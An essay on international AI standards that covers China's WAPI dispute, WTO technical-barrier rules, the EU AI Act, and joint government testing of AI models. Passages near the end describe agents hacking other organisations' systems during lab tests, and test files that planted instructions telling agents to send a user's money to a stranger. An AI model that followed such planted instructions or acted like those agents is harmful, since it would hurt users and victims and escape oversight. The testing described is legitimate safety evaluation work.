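Before China asked ISO and IEC to approve WAPI, its wireless security standard, it tried to make the standard compulsory at home. WAPI was an alternative to the security built into Wi-Fi, and from June 2004 companies would have needed it to sell wireless equipment in China. American chip makers refused to support it, the American government objected, and China backed down. No court ruled on the dispute, although the World Trade Organization (WTO) has rules for such cases. Those rules could help a country that wants to require a shared AI safety standard, but they can't make an unwilling country adopt one.

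### A standard with compulsory partners

Wi-Fi products follow the 802.11 standards of the IEEE, an engineers' association based in the United States. Attackers could easily break WEP, the security method in early versions. In *WAPI*, Gao (2008) recounts that China's information industry ministry formed a group of research institutes and companies in August 2001 to develop a safer method. China published the result as a national standard in May 2003. In November regulators announced that nobody could make, import or sell non-compliant wireless equipment in China from 1 December, although they gave foreign companies until 1 June 2004.

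Foreign companies objected more to how they had to get the standard than to the standard itself. The government treated WAPI's encryption algorithm as a state secret and shared it only with selected Chinese firms, including Huawei and Lenovo. Gao counts 11 of these firms, while the South China Morning Post's *Wapi standard applies to all companies* gives 24. A foreign manufacturer had to reach a production agreement with one of them, even if the two competed. The Chinese firm could ask for a high fee and might learn how the foreign company's chips worked. An AI standard could cause similar trouble if only a few laboratories were approved to run the test, because a developer might have to show its model to people with ties to a rival.

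Broadcom, then the world's largest maker of Wi-Fi chips, warned in January 2004 that it might stay out of the Chinese market rather than risk its trade secrets. The Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry group, threatened that its members would stop shipping to China after the deadline. On 5 April Intel said it had no plans to sell chips that supported WAPI. China had no substitute ready. The computer maker Founder was the only Chinese company to report that its products had passed certification. Two ministry officials cited by Gao said Founder's network equipment was too expensive to make and did not work with existing Wi-Fi.

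In March 2004 the American secretaries of state and commerce and the US Trade Representative wrote jointly to two Chinese vice premiers. *Securing The Future of Wi-Fi*, a presentation from an American trade association (Rollins, 2004), quotes their warning that forcing companies to invest with Chinese partners and hand over technology "would appear to be inconsistent with China's WTO commitments". Members of Congress asked President George W. Bush to bring a WTO case.

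The two governments settled first. On 21 April, at a meeting of their joint trade commission, China agreed to postpone the requirement indefinitely, revise the standard after hearing from Chinese and foreign firms, and take part in international work on wireless encryption. IEEE Spectrum's *Top U.S. Officials Successfully Defend IEEE's WiFi Standard* also reports that the United States agreed in return to ease restrictions on exporting some high-technology products to China. Gao adds that Washington promised to support China's bid for "market economy" status at the WTO, which would have made it harder for other countries to impose anti-dumping duties on Chinese goods.

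### The ballot of 2006

In July 2004 China applied to make WAPI an international standard, in competition with 802.11i, the IEEE's own improvement to Wi-Fi security. The United States denied visas to three of the five Chinese experts who were due to attend a meeting in Florida that November. In February 2005 the organisers of a meeting in Frankfurt took WAPI off the agenda, and the Chinese delegation walked out. ISO and IEC eventually put both proposals to a vote under the fast-track procedure.

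The ballot paper, ISO/IEC's *Specifications for Enhanced Security* (2005), shows that voting on WAPI ran from 7 October 2005 to 7 March 2006, and that approval required at least 75 per cent of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. Gao gives the results:

| Proposal | Countries voting | In favour | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 802.11i | 31 | 24 | 77% |
| WAPI | 30 | 8 | 27% |

The shares would be slightly higher if any of these countries abstained.

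China's standards agency appealed twice, in April and May 2006, and accused the IEEE of conspiracy and intimidation. The group that developed WAPI said it had 49 pieces of evidence that the IEEE had misled voters, according to InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat*. The IEEE did lobby. In a January 2006 letter, IEEE (2006) urged countries to approve 802.11i, reject WAPI and then work on adding WAPI's technology to international standards. China also had good reason to complain about the visas. But WAPI needed about 23 votes and got eight, and lobbying and missing experts probably don't explain a gap that large.

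Voters had their own reasons to prefer 802.11i. The IEEE said people already owned more than 200 million devices that could use it, and WAPI was incompatible with 802.11i. Some ISO members also worried that WAPI's developers had not disclosed all of the technology, so nobody outside China could rule out a hidden way to read encrypted messages. A joint AI standard would face the same suspicion if one country kept the test questions secret and asked others to trust the scores, which is another reason to leave the questions with each country's testers.

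### Why China backed down, and how WAPI returned

The chip makers' refusal probably did most to settle the dispute in 2004. Without a deal by the deadline, Chinese companies would have had almost no wireless products to sell, and Chinese computer makers would have suffered along with Intel. China's market was big enough to make foreign firms negotiate, but not to make them share their designs. The diplomatic bargain then let Beijing back down and still get something in return. The ballot two years later kept WAPI from becoming an international standard, but China could still use it at home.

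In December 2005 three Chinese ministries told government offices to give priority to domestic wireless technology when buying equipment. China had not accepted the WTO's rules on government procurement, so it was free to do this. In a 2009 position paper for the international committee, the China National Body wrote that China would not adopt 802.11i into its national standard, even though 802.11i had become part of the international one.

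WAPI got a second chance with mobile phones. China had never approved a handset that could connect to the internet over a local wireless network, so foreign manufacturers had to disable Wi-Fi on phones they sold there. The iPhone that China Unicom began selling in October 2009 had no Wi-Fi (McDonald, 2009, *iPhone Reaches China Without WiFi Access*). By then the industry ministry had told American officials that it would approve phones with Wi-Fi, but only if they also supported WAPI. The following spring, Chinese regulators approved what appeared to be an iPhone with both, according to iClarified's *China Approves iPhone With WAPI Wi-Fi* (2010).

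The WAPI requirement that had failed in 2004 now worked, largely because it was much easier to meet. Manufacturers could keep Wi-Fi and add WAPI beside it, so the same phone would still connect to networks abroad. China had also said in 2006 that it would license WAPI to foreign companies, not just to a few domestic ones. Manufacturers also had more to gain by complying, since the United States now described China as the world's leading market for handsets. An AI developer might accept an additional Chinese or American test for similar reasons, as long as it didn't have to give up its own safety system or reveal how its model worked.

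The United States complained about the phone rule in the WTO's *Transitional Review Mechanism Pursuant to Section 18 of the Protocol* (2009), a set of questions it put to China. Chinese officials had told the Americans that no written measure contained the requirement, and China had not notified it to the WTO. This made a legal challenge difficult, because WTO rules define a technical regulation as a document and China could have argued that an unwritten rule wasn't one. American and Chinese officials already control AI in the same informal way when they decide privately which models a developer may release.

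### How a voluntary standard gains legal weight

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) limits how governments regulate products. Under Article 2.4, when a country decides it needs a technical regulation and a relevant international standard exists or is nearly finished, it must use the standard as a basis for the regulation. The exception is when the standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Under Article 2.5, if a regulation accords with the standard and pursues an aim that the agreement names, such as health, safety or national security, other members must presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

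China therefore had a legal reason to want ISO's approval, because WAPI would have been much easier to defend as a condition of sale if it were an international standard. In 2004 China could have argued that the existing Wi-Fi standard was ineffective because its security was broken. That defence might have justified requiring better encryption, but not making foreign companies work with Chinese competitors. By 2009 the defence was weaker because 802.11i was part of the international standard, and the United States, using the wording of Article 2.4, asked why Wi-Fi would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for China's purposes.

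A dispute about sardines shows how much weight Article 2.4 can give to a voluntary document. In 1978 the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a United Nations food standards body, adopted a standard for tinned sardines. It reserved the plain name "sardines" for *Sardina pilchardus*, a fish found mainly around Europe, but let sellers of related species use the word with a qualifier, as in "Pacific sardines". A 1989 European Community regulation barred all other species from carrying the name, even with a qualifier. Peru, which exported a Pacific species, complained in 2001.

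The European Community argued that only a few countries had approved the standard, according to Just Food's *WTO confirms illegal nature of EU norms for sardine trade names*. The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals from its dispute panels, ruled against the Community in September 2002. Its report, WTO's *European Communities* (2002), dealt with several questions that would also arise for AI. The Appellate Body decided that a standard counts even if the body that issued it did not adopt it by consensus, as InforMEA explains. It also found that Article 2.4 covers regulations older than the TBT Agreement, and that a regulation is not "based on" a standard if it contradicts that standard. Although the standard was voluntary, it led the Community to change its rules in 2003 so that Peruvian producers could use the word "sardines" together with the scientific name of their fish.

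A 2012 ruling by the WTO's Appellate Body would not help a standards body that only the United States and China could join. Mexico had relied on a standard from a dolphin conservation agreement to challenge American rules for labelling tuna as "dolphin-safe". The Appellate Body rejected that part of Mexico's case because new countries could join the agreement only by invitation. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024) quotes the Appellate Body's reasoning that a body is open if the invitation follows automatically once a country expresses interest. *Tuna* (2012), a commentary on the ruling, adds that a body can qualify even if it has written only one standard and mainly does other work, but it must also be "recognized" and follow principles such as transparency.

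A US-China body could solve this problem by letting every WTO member join, but the two powers would then lose exclusive control. It could instead submit its finished standard to SC 42 through the fast-track route. WAICO's standards would likewise count under Article 2.4 only if its membership is genuinely open.

Whether a document counts as an international standard also depends on its wording. A WTO panel found that guidelines adopted under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty were not an international standard, partly because they did not set out product requirements "for common and repeated use". A statement by two presidents that AI should remain under human control would almost certainly fail on the same ground, though a document that specified a test method and a pass mark might qualify.

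### What the rules would do for an AI standard

Suppose ISO and IEC adopted a standard barring the sale of any AI product that raises people's success rate at planning a biological attack by more than 10 percentage points. The table shows how the TBT Agreement would probably treat four countries, assuming it applies to the product.

| What the country requires | Likely position under the TBT Agreement |
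|---|---|
| The 10-point limit | Presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade |
| A 5-point limit | Open to challenge, but defensible if the 10-point limit would not give the protection it wants |
| A different test that has nothing to do with the standard | In breach, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate |
| Nothing | No breach |

A country that challenged the 5-point limit would have to show that 10 points was good enough for the regulating country's purpose. That would be difficult if the regulating country had chosen 5 points because it wanted more safety. The regulating country could still lose if a less restrictive rule would have protected people equally well.

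Article 2.4 applies only to governments that have decided to regulate, so a country with no requirements does not violate it. The agreement therefore restrains governments with strict or unusual rules but not those with lax ones, which is the opposite of what a safety standard needs. It would not have stopped the United States from exporting a dangerous model or required China to test one.

The rules are more useful to importing countries. If India and Brazil made the 10-point limit a condition of sale, Washington would struggle to portray it as disguised protection for Indian or Brazilian companies. This makes the conditions of sale LaForge and Orr recommend easier to defend in law. It is also a good reason to pass a US-China standard through an open body before other countries adopt it.

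Trager's proposal to restrict trade with uncertified countries would face more difficulty, because WTO members generally have to treat each other's products equally. But there is a helpful precedent in the US ban on shrimp from countries not certified as protecting sea turtles well enough during fishing. The WTO's Appellate Body objected in 1998 to how rigidly and unevenly American officials applied the ban, but in 2001 it accepted a revised version that recognised foreign programmes with comparable results. An AI scheme would need similar flexibility in how countries could meet the standard. Governments using it would also have to justify withholding chips and other exports, which the shrimp case did not involve.

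### Is an AI model a product?

The TBT Agreement covers goods, so it would apply fairly clearly to a robot or a medical scanner that contains AI, but perhaps not to a chatbot that runs in California and answers a user in Jakarta. Da Fonseca Azevedo finds that governments have avoided deciding the question. When they notify AI rules to the WTO, they must say which products the rules cover, and their answers differ. The European Union filed its AI Act under information technology, while Kenya put a code of practice for AI under a customs category for electrical machinery.

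If a chatbot is a service, the WTO's agreement on services applies. That agreement gives international standards a much smaller role and has no equivalent of the Article 2.4 duty to base regulations on them. Many of its obligations depend on which services each country has agreed to open to foreign suppliers. Digital rules already come up on both the goods and services sides of the WTO. The WTO's *Services meetings focus on LDCs, remittance costs and environmental services classification* reports that members discussed Chinese and Vietnamese cybersecurity measures in the council for services, not in the TBT committee.

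Even for goods, a technical regulation must set out the characteristics of an identifiable product or related production methods. A limit on how much help a model gives to someone building a weapon could count as a product characteristic. A rule that humans must supervise recursive self-improvement concerns how a model is made, and the Appellate Body has said that a production method must have a "sufficient nexus" to the product's characteristics. A developer could argue that two models with the same abilities are the same product, however much AI was involved in making them. If the developer never sells the model, there may be no trade for WTO rules to govern.

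The agreement is therefore best suited to AI sold as part of a machine. Frontier developers mostly sell online access to their models or let people download them, so a country that wanted to rely on Article 2.4 would first have to establish that it applies to those models.

### Security exceptions and the missing court

WTO rules also let countries put security ahead of trade. Under Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a member may take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations".

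Governments disagree about how far the exception extends. In 2019 a panel in a case between Ukraine and Russia decided that it could check whether an emergency existed. In 2022 panels rejected America's claim that security justified its tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States maintains that each country judges its own security interests and that panels have no authority to review that judgment. The United States and China could both easily connect frontier AI with security, since WAPI's developers defended even a Wi-Fi standard as a matter of sovereignty and security.

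A country that wins a WTO case may not get a final ruling. The Appellate Body needs three members to hear an appeal, and it has had too few since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments. A losing government can therefore keep a ruling from taking effect by appealing it. The United States did this in October 2020, after a panel found that its tariffs on Chinese goods broke WTO rules.

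China, the EU and some other WTO members have agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators. In July 2025, arbitrators under this arrangement ruled largely for the EU in a case about Chinese court orders over patents on technical standards. The United States has not joined. China could therefore get a final decision on a complaint about a European AI rule, but a final decision on an American rule would require the United States to let the panel's ruling stand.

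Even if the Appellate Body were restored, the WTO's penalty would be poorly suited to unsafe AI. If a government loses a case and refuses to change its rule, the winning government may raise tariffs to roughly match the value of the trade it has lost. That is reasonable compensation for lost sardine exports, but it bears no relation to the harm a dangerous model could do. The United States and China also impose large tariffs on each other already, without WTO authorization.

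### AI in the TBT committee

Governments use the WTO far more for discussion than for litigation. By July 2024 they had sent 54,643 notifications under the TBT Agreement and raised 835 specific trade concerns, but these had led to only 11 disputes, according to WTO figures that da Fonseca Azevedo cites. She estimates that about 500 of the notifications involved digital products, including AI, and that members raised 51 concerns about such products. When a government notifies the WTO of a draft rule early, foreign companies can object before it becomes law, which might have prevented some of the trouble over WAPI. But da Fonseca Azevedo describes the discussions as superficial, and governments often settle their concerns privately without publishing the result.

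The committee has since given AI more attention. In October 2025 it prepared for talks the next month on critical and emerging technologies (WTO, *Committee reviews work on transparency, discusses AI, semiconductors, metrology in trade*, 2025). Its annual review, republished by Business and Maritime West Africa, lists that session, which covered AI and semiconductors, among eight it held during the year. The review also records two decisions to improve how members notify their measures. The WTO's main publication on AI, *World Trade Report 2025* (2025), concentrates on how AI and trade could support broad-based growth. *Artificial Intelligence and Trade* (Benifei, 2026), a March 2026 paper for a meeting of parliamentarians alongside the WTO's ministerial conference in Cameroon, notes that AI affects goods, services and data flows all at once. Governments have been avoiding this same difficulty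 in their notifications, and there is still no known WTO ruling on it.

The EU notified the WTO of its draft AI Act in November 2021. In March 2022, China objected that the draft defined an AI system too broadly and that officials should not have access to a system's source code. The source code objection was much like the trade secrets argument that foreign chip makers had made about WAPI. The EU replied that officials would have to give reasons before seeing the code, and that its definition followed the OECD's. The committee could not decide who was right. In a formal dispute, China might have argued that the OECD does not write international standards in the WTO's sense, because it is a group of mostly rich countries that new members join by invitation. In July 2022, SC 42, where China has a vote, published its own definition of an AI system.

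## How the European Union turns AI standards into conditions of sale

A country or bloc with enough customers can make foreign companies follow an AI standard if they want to sell there, even though WTO rules can't make a country adopt one. The European Union does this through its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and covers companies that offer AI in the EU, wherever they are based. Most leading American developers have signed a code of practice under the Act. But many of the Act's standards are late, and no AI developer is known to have paid a fine under its rules for general-purpose models. The Act also probably doesn't cover a model that its developer keeps in-house.

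### How a standard gets its legal effect

Many of the Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, help the police or control critical infrastructure. Their providers must manage risks, keep logs and allow human oversight, among other things. The law states these duties in general terms and leaves the engineering detail to standards, which take four steps:

1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, requests standards from CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC.
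2. A joint committee of the two bodies, JTC 21, writes drafts, and national standards bodies comment and vote on them.
3. The Commission checks whether each standard accurately reflects the law.
4. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this citation creates a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators must presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Suppose a Californian company sells software in Germany that ranks job applicants. If the company follows a cited standard on record-keeping, a German regulator who thinks its logs are inadequate has to show why. Otherwise, the company would have to show that its logs are adequate. The presumption wouldn't help if the software discriminated against women, because that falls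 under a different requirement.

The standard is voluntary, since the company may keep records in its own way and prove that they are good enough. But most companies would rather follow the standard than make that case to regulators in 27 countries.

### How late standards delayed the law

The Commission made its first request in May 2023, according to the Joint Research Centre, its in-house research service. Lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, so the drafters worked from a text that could change. The Commission later issued a revised request to match the final law. The first standard for the Act, on quality management, came out in July 2026. The Commission cited it on 14 October, 41 months after the first request, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation.

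| Standard | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in the Official Journal in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft sent to national bodies in May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft sent to national bodies in May 2026, publication planned for January 2027 |

CEN-CENELEC's cybersecurity draft, *prEN 18282*, reached national bodies more than eight months after its due date, according to its catalogue entry. The other draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), covers the subject that a safety threshold would depend on most.

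JTC 21 could not save time by adopting ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard from 2023. BSI (2026) explains in a presentation on the new European standard that ISO/IEC 42001 does not match the duties listed in Article 17 of the Act. For example, it does not require a strategy for complying with the regulation. A joint US-China standard would have to pass the same comparison with the wording of EU law before the Commission could cite it.

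To speed up their work, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a late draft could skip the final vote if national bodies had supported it at the earlier comment stage. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says the drafters will address the comments in the next version. The two organizations also planned a smaller group to finish the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus. Their concern is reasonable, because a serious flaw found by one country may now be fixed only after the standard is in use. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has also examined a complaint about the openness of the process and the range of experts on the committee.

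These measures came too late to save the original timetable. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law came into force that moved them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites the late standards as one reason compliance was harder than expected. When a law depends on unwritten standards, slow drafting can delay it. Such delays benefit companies that dislike the law, and companies employ many of the drafters.

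### The code for general-purpose models

Frontier models come under separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and are built into other companies' products. All providers of general-purpose models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, ten times the level at which Trager and colleagues suggested licensing in 2023.

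These duties began in August 2025, before any European standard existed for them, so the Commission relies on a voluntary code. Independent experts drafted its three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The code gives no presumption of conformity, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

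The safety chapter is stricter than ISO/IEC 42001 in some ways. It names risks that developers must examine, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The planned US-China incident channel still has no such deadlines. But developers set their own levels of acceptable risk, as they do under California's law. The Commission can challenge a developer that sets them too high.

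Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025), but it did sign a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. No major Chinese developer appears on the Commission's list. The Act still binds Meta and any Chinese company that offers a model in the EU, but they have to prove compliance another way.

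### What the Commission has done with its powers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from these developers, test their models, order corrections and impose fines. It can also restrict access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

So far, the AI Office has mostly requested information from companies. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

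The harder case concerns the agents that broke into other organisations' systems during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both. By late November the Commission had asked for more detail, including the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also summarises an open letter from civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers, who want the Commission to be ready to evaluate models, fine developers and remove models from the market. They note that the most demanding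 duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and want the EU to check claims about computing power and test results.

### Is the fine big enough?

The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The €15 million limit applies only to companies with less than €500 million in turnover. The Act's highest fines, up to 7 per cent of turnover, are for practices it bans.

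In this invented example, a developer has a turnover of €40 billion, of which €6 billion (15 per cent) comes from the EU. It keeps half of that €6 billion after the cost of serving its EU customers.

| Outcome | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|
| Maximum fine (3% of €40 billion) | €1.2 billion once |
| Leaving the EU | €3 billion a year |
| An order keeping its models off the EU market for six months | €1.5 billion |

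The developer would rather pay the fine than leave the EU market, but a ban lasting more than about five months would cost it more than the maximum fine. This supports the view of Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, that an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a penalty. He also expects such corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

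The fine alone might not stop the developer from skipping a safety test. Suppose its next model will add €8 billion a year to its worldwide profit, and proper testing would delay the release by three months, at a cost of €2 billion. If the developer sees a 50 per cent chance of the maximum fine, its expected penalty is only €0.6 billion. Adding a year's ban from the EU market would raise the expected penalty to €2.1 billion, just enough to make testing worthwhile.

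These incentives depend on how much the developer sells in Europe. If it earned only 6 per cent of its turnover there, its yearly EU profit would equal the maximum fine, and leaving would be much easier to consider. A Chinese developer that gives its models away and earns almost nothing in Europe would lose even less by leaving.

### Do European rules spread worldwide?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules can spread through markets to countries that never voted for them. A company that must change its product for Europe may find it cheaper to sell the same version everywhere. Apple, for example, switched the iPhone's charging port to USB-C worldwide in September 2023, more than a year before an EU deadline for phones sold in Europe.

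Companies reacted less consistently to the EU's data protection law of 2018. Microsoft gave customers worldwide the main rights that the law gave Europeans. Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish terms of service to its American ones, which kept the law from covering them. A software company can treat users differently by country at little cost, whereas Apple would have had to make two kinds of phone.

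AI companies have also withheld products from the EU. Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 models, released in 2024, did not let people and companies based in the EU use the versions that process images. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones about six months after American ones and blamed the delay on the EU's competition rules. When Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI blocked the service there for about four weeks, then restored it with age checks and new privacy options. These disputes were mainly about privacy and competition, so they are only indirect evidence of how companies will respond to the AI Act.

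Safety testing should spread more easily than privacy settings. A developer usually trains one model and sells it everywhere, so if it tests the model for help with biological weapons to satisfy EU rules, customers in Brazil get a tested model too. Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* likewise considers it infeasible to develop wholly separate AI products for one market. However, a developer can release the model elsewhere and keep it out of Europe until the tests are finished. The delay would protect Europeans from some misuse, but not from someone in another country using the model to help launch a cyberattack on a European hospital.

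It is hard to tell how much the AI Act has changed developers' behaviour. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published their own safety frameworks before the code existed. If they now test their models in every market, they may be continuing what they already did. A developer that introduced a test because of the code and then applied the result to its releases outside Europe would be better evidence.

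### What the EU can't reach

The AI Act exempts military and national security uses, as well as research and testing before a model goes on the market. It is therefore unclear whether the Act covers the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach.

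The Commission's reading makes sense as policy, because an attack harms its victim whether or not the model was on sale. It is harder to reconcile with the law's wording, since a company that loses control of a model has not offered it to anyone. The Commission is in a stronger position if the developer later sells the same model in Europe, because it can then ask how the developer handled risks during development.

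If a company uses a model only for its own AI research, the Commission may never have any sales of that model to restrict. It could still threaten sales of the company's other products, but it would need a breach of EU law to justify that.

Freely downloadable models create a different gap. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. App stores in Italy removed DeepSeek's app, but anyone there could still download the model itself. An order under the AI Act would not stop such downloads either.

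### A combined market of middle powers

Other countries could join their markets to Europe's. In October 2026, LaForge and Orr proposed that middle powers make access to their combined markets conditional on safety tests and independent audits. They also want these governments to share testing facilities and monitor incidents together. According to PYMNTS, they note that more than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for closer coordination and an international AI agency. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* (2026) reports that some experts want Canada to lead such a coalition.

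Suppose the required tests and audits would cost the developer in the earlier example €500 million a year, including delays. A country that provides 2 per cent of the developer's turnover brings in €400 million in profit, so the developer would leave if that country acted alone. Ten such countries with the same requirements bring in €4 billion, so the developer would pay for the tests. But if each country required its own €500 million test, the developer would leave all ten. The coalition therefore needs a common standard as well as a large market.

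Its members would still depend on the companies they were regulating. The Korea Times puts the EU's share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 5 per cent, so Europe could not quickly replace the American services its businesses use. Leicht thinks it is unrealistic for middle powers to pursue leverage, and that their safety advocates should concentrate on making the use of AI go well at home. This objection is strongest against rules that would keep the best models out for years. It is weaker against tests and audits, which cost a developer much less than losing a large market, and American companies need foreign revenue to pay for their data centres.

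American retaliation may be the bigger danger, because it could hit industries unrelated to AI. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a competition law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". If he responded to AI audits with tariffs on cars, European and Japanese carmakers would press their governments to drop the audits. Trump could also offer Japan, India or Brazil lower tariffs for leaving the coalition, since each deals with Washington separately, while EU members negotiate on trade together.

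Washington would find it harder to attack EU requirements based on a test method it had written with China. If SC 42 adopted such a method, CEN and CENELEC could turn it into a European standard under their existing agreements with ISO and IEC. The Commission could then cite that standard under the AI Act if it met the law's requirements. American and Chinese developers would have a legal reason to use the method for models they sell in Europe, even if neither government required it at home.

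## Whether one country can check another's compliance

A test method that the United States and China wrote together would be of little use if their testers got different results from the same model. The best evidence on how easily that happens comes from an international network of government AI institutes, which has run three joint tests without China. In those tests, scores varied with the grader, the settings and possibly the wording of the instructions. Governments can still check some standards fairly well, particularly those for models that anyone can use. Checking a limit on what a developer does inside its laboratory would require inspectors with access to the developer's secrets.

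### Ten institutes and three joint tests

The network started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute, lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, and no Chinese institute appears in the published lists of participants in the joint tests.

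American involvement has been uneven. CAISI hosted the December meeting, and NIST (2026) said in February that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. But *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that the United States took no part in the July 2025 joint test, and that the network had published no others since.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in 2024 on one of Meta's open Llama models. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* calls it a "proof-of-concept". The two later exercises produced much more evidence.

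In February 2025 the institutes tested whether models refuse harmful requests equally well in ten languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, on subjects from violent crime to piracy. Singapore's institute ran them on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. An AI model graded the answers, and then people from the institutes did. The human graders found one model's answers acceptable 85.1 per cent of the time on average, and the other's 73.7 per cent.

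The AI grader disagreed with the human graders on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 10.6 per cent of the Mandarin ones. In most of these disagreements, the model had opened with a warning and then given the harmful information anyway, and the AI grader had treated the answer as safe because of the warning. Differences in national law also complicated the grading. One prompt tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian graders pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. American and Chinese graders would find many more legal differences unless they kept to dangers that both countries' laws treat alike.

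The July 2025 exercise tested agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending emails or running code. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks on fraud and leaks of private information, which the institutes ran in English and eight other languages. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained an instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The agents used simulated tools, so they could do no real damage.

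One model behaved safely on about 46 per cent of tasks on average and the other on about 23 per cent. Two AI graders disagreed with the human graders more often than in the earlier exercise. Depending on the language, one disagreed on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, the human graders marked it as a failure, but some AI graders marked it as a pass because the agent had not finished. The human graders also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name.

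### How the settings changed the scores

British, European and Australian testers also gave two open models a set of hacking puzzles. They ran each puzzle ten times, then changed one setting at a time to see how much each change affected the scores.

One setting was temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, one model's average score on 79 puzzles fell by about 39 per cent. The other model's score hardly changed, probably because its other settings already limited randomness. The report's closing summary mixes up the two models, so even a careful team can misreport such results.

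The wording of a test's instructions may also affect the result. One model solved 67.5 per cent of the same puzzles with the standard instructions but 62.0 per cent when the testers added instructions on how to reason. If a standard barred the release of any model that solved more than 65 per cent, this model would comply only when tested with the added instructions. But the report's overall statistical analysis found no significant effect from the instructions, so some of the gap could be chance.

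Faults in the test lowered some scores. The instructions for one puzzle gave the wrong file name, which made four of the ten attempts fail. Signs of technical trouble, such as missing files and timeouts, appeared in 13 per cent of one model's failures and 40 per cent of the other's. The models could have worked around many of these faults, but a tester who fixed the faults might report that the same models were more dangerous.

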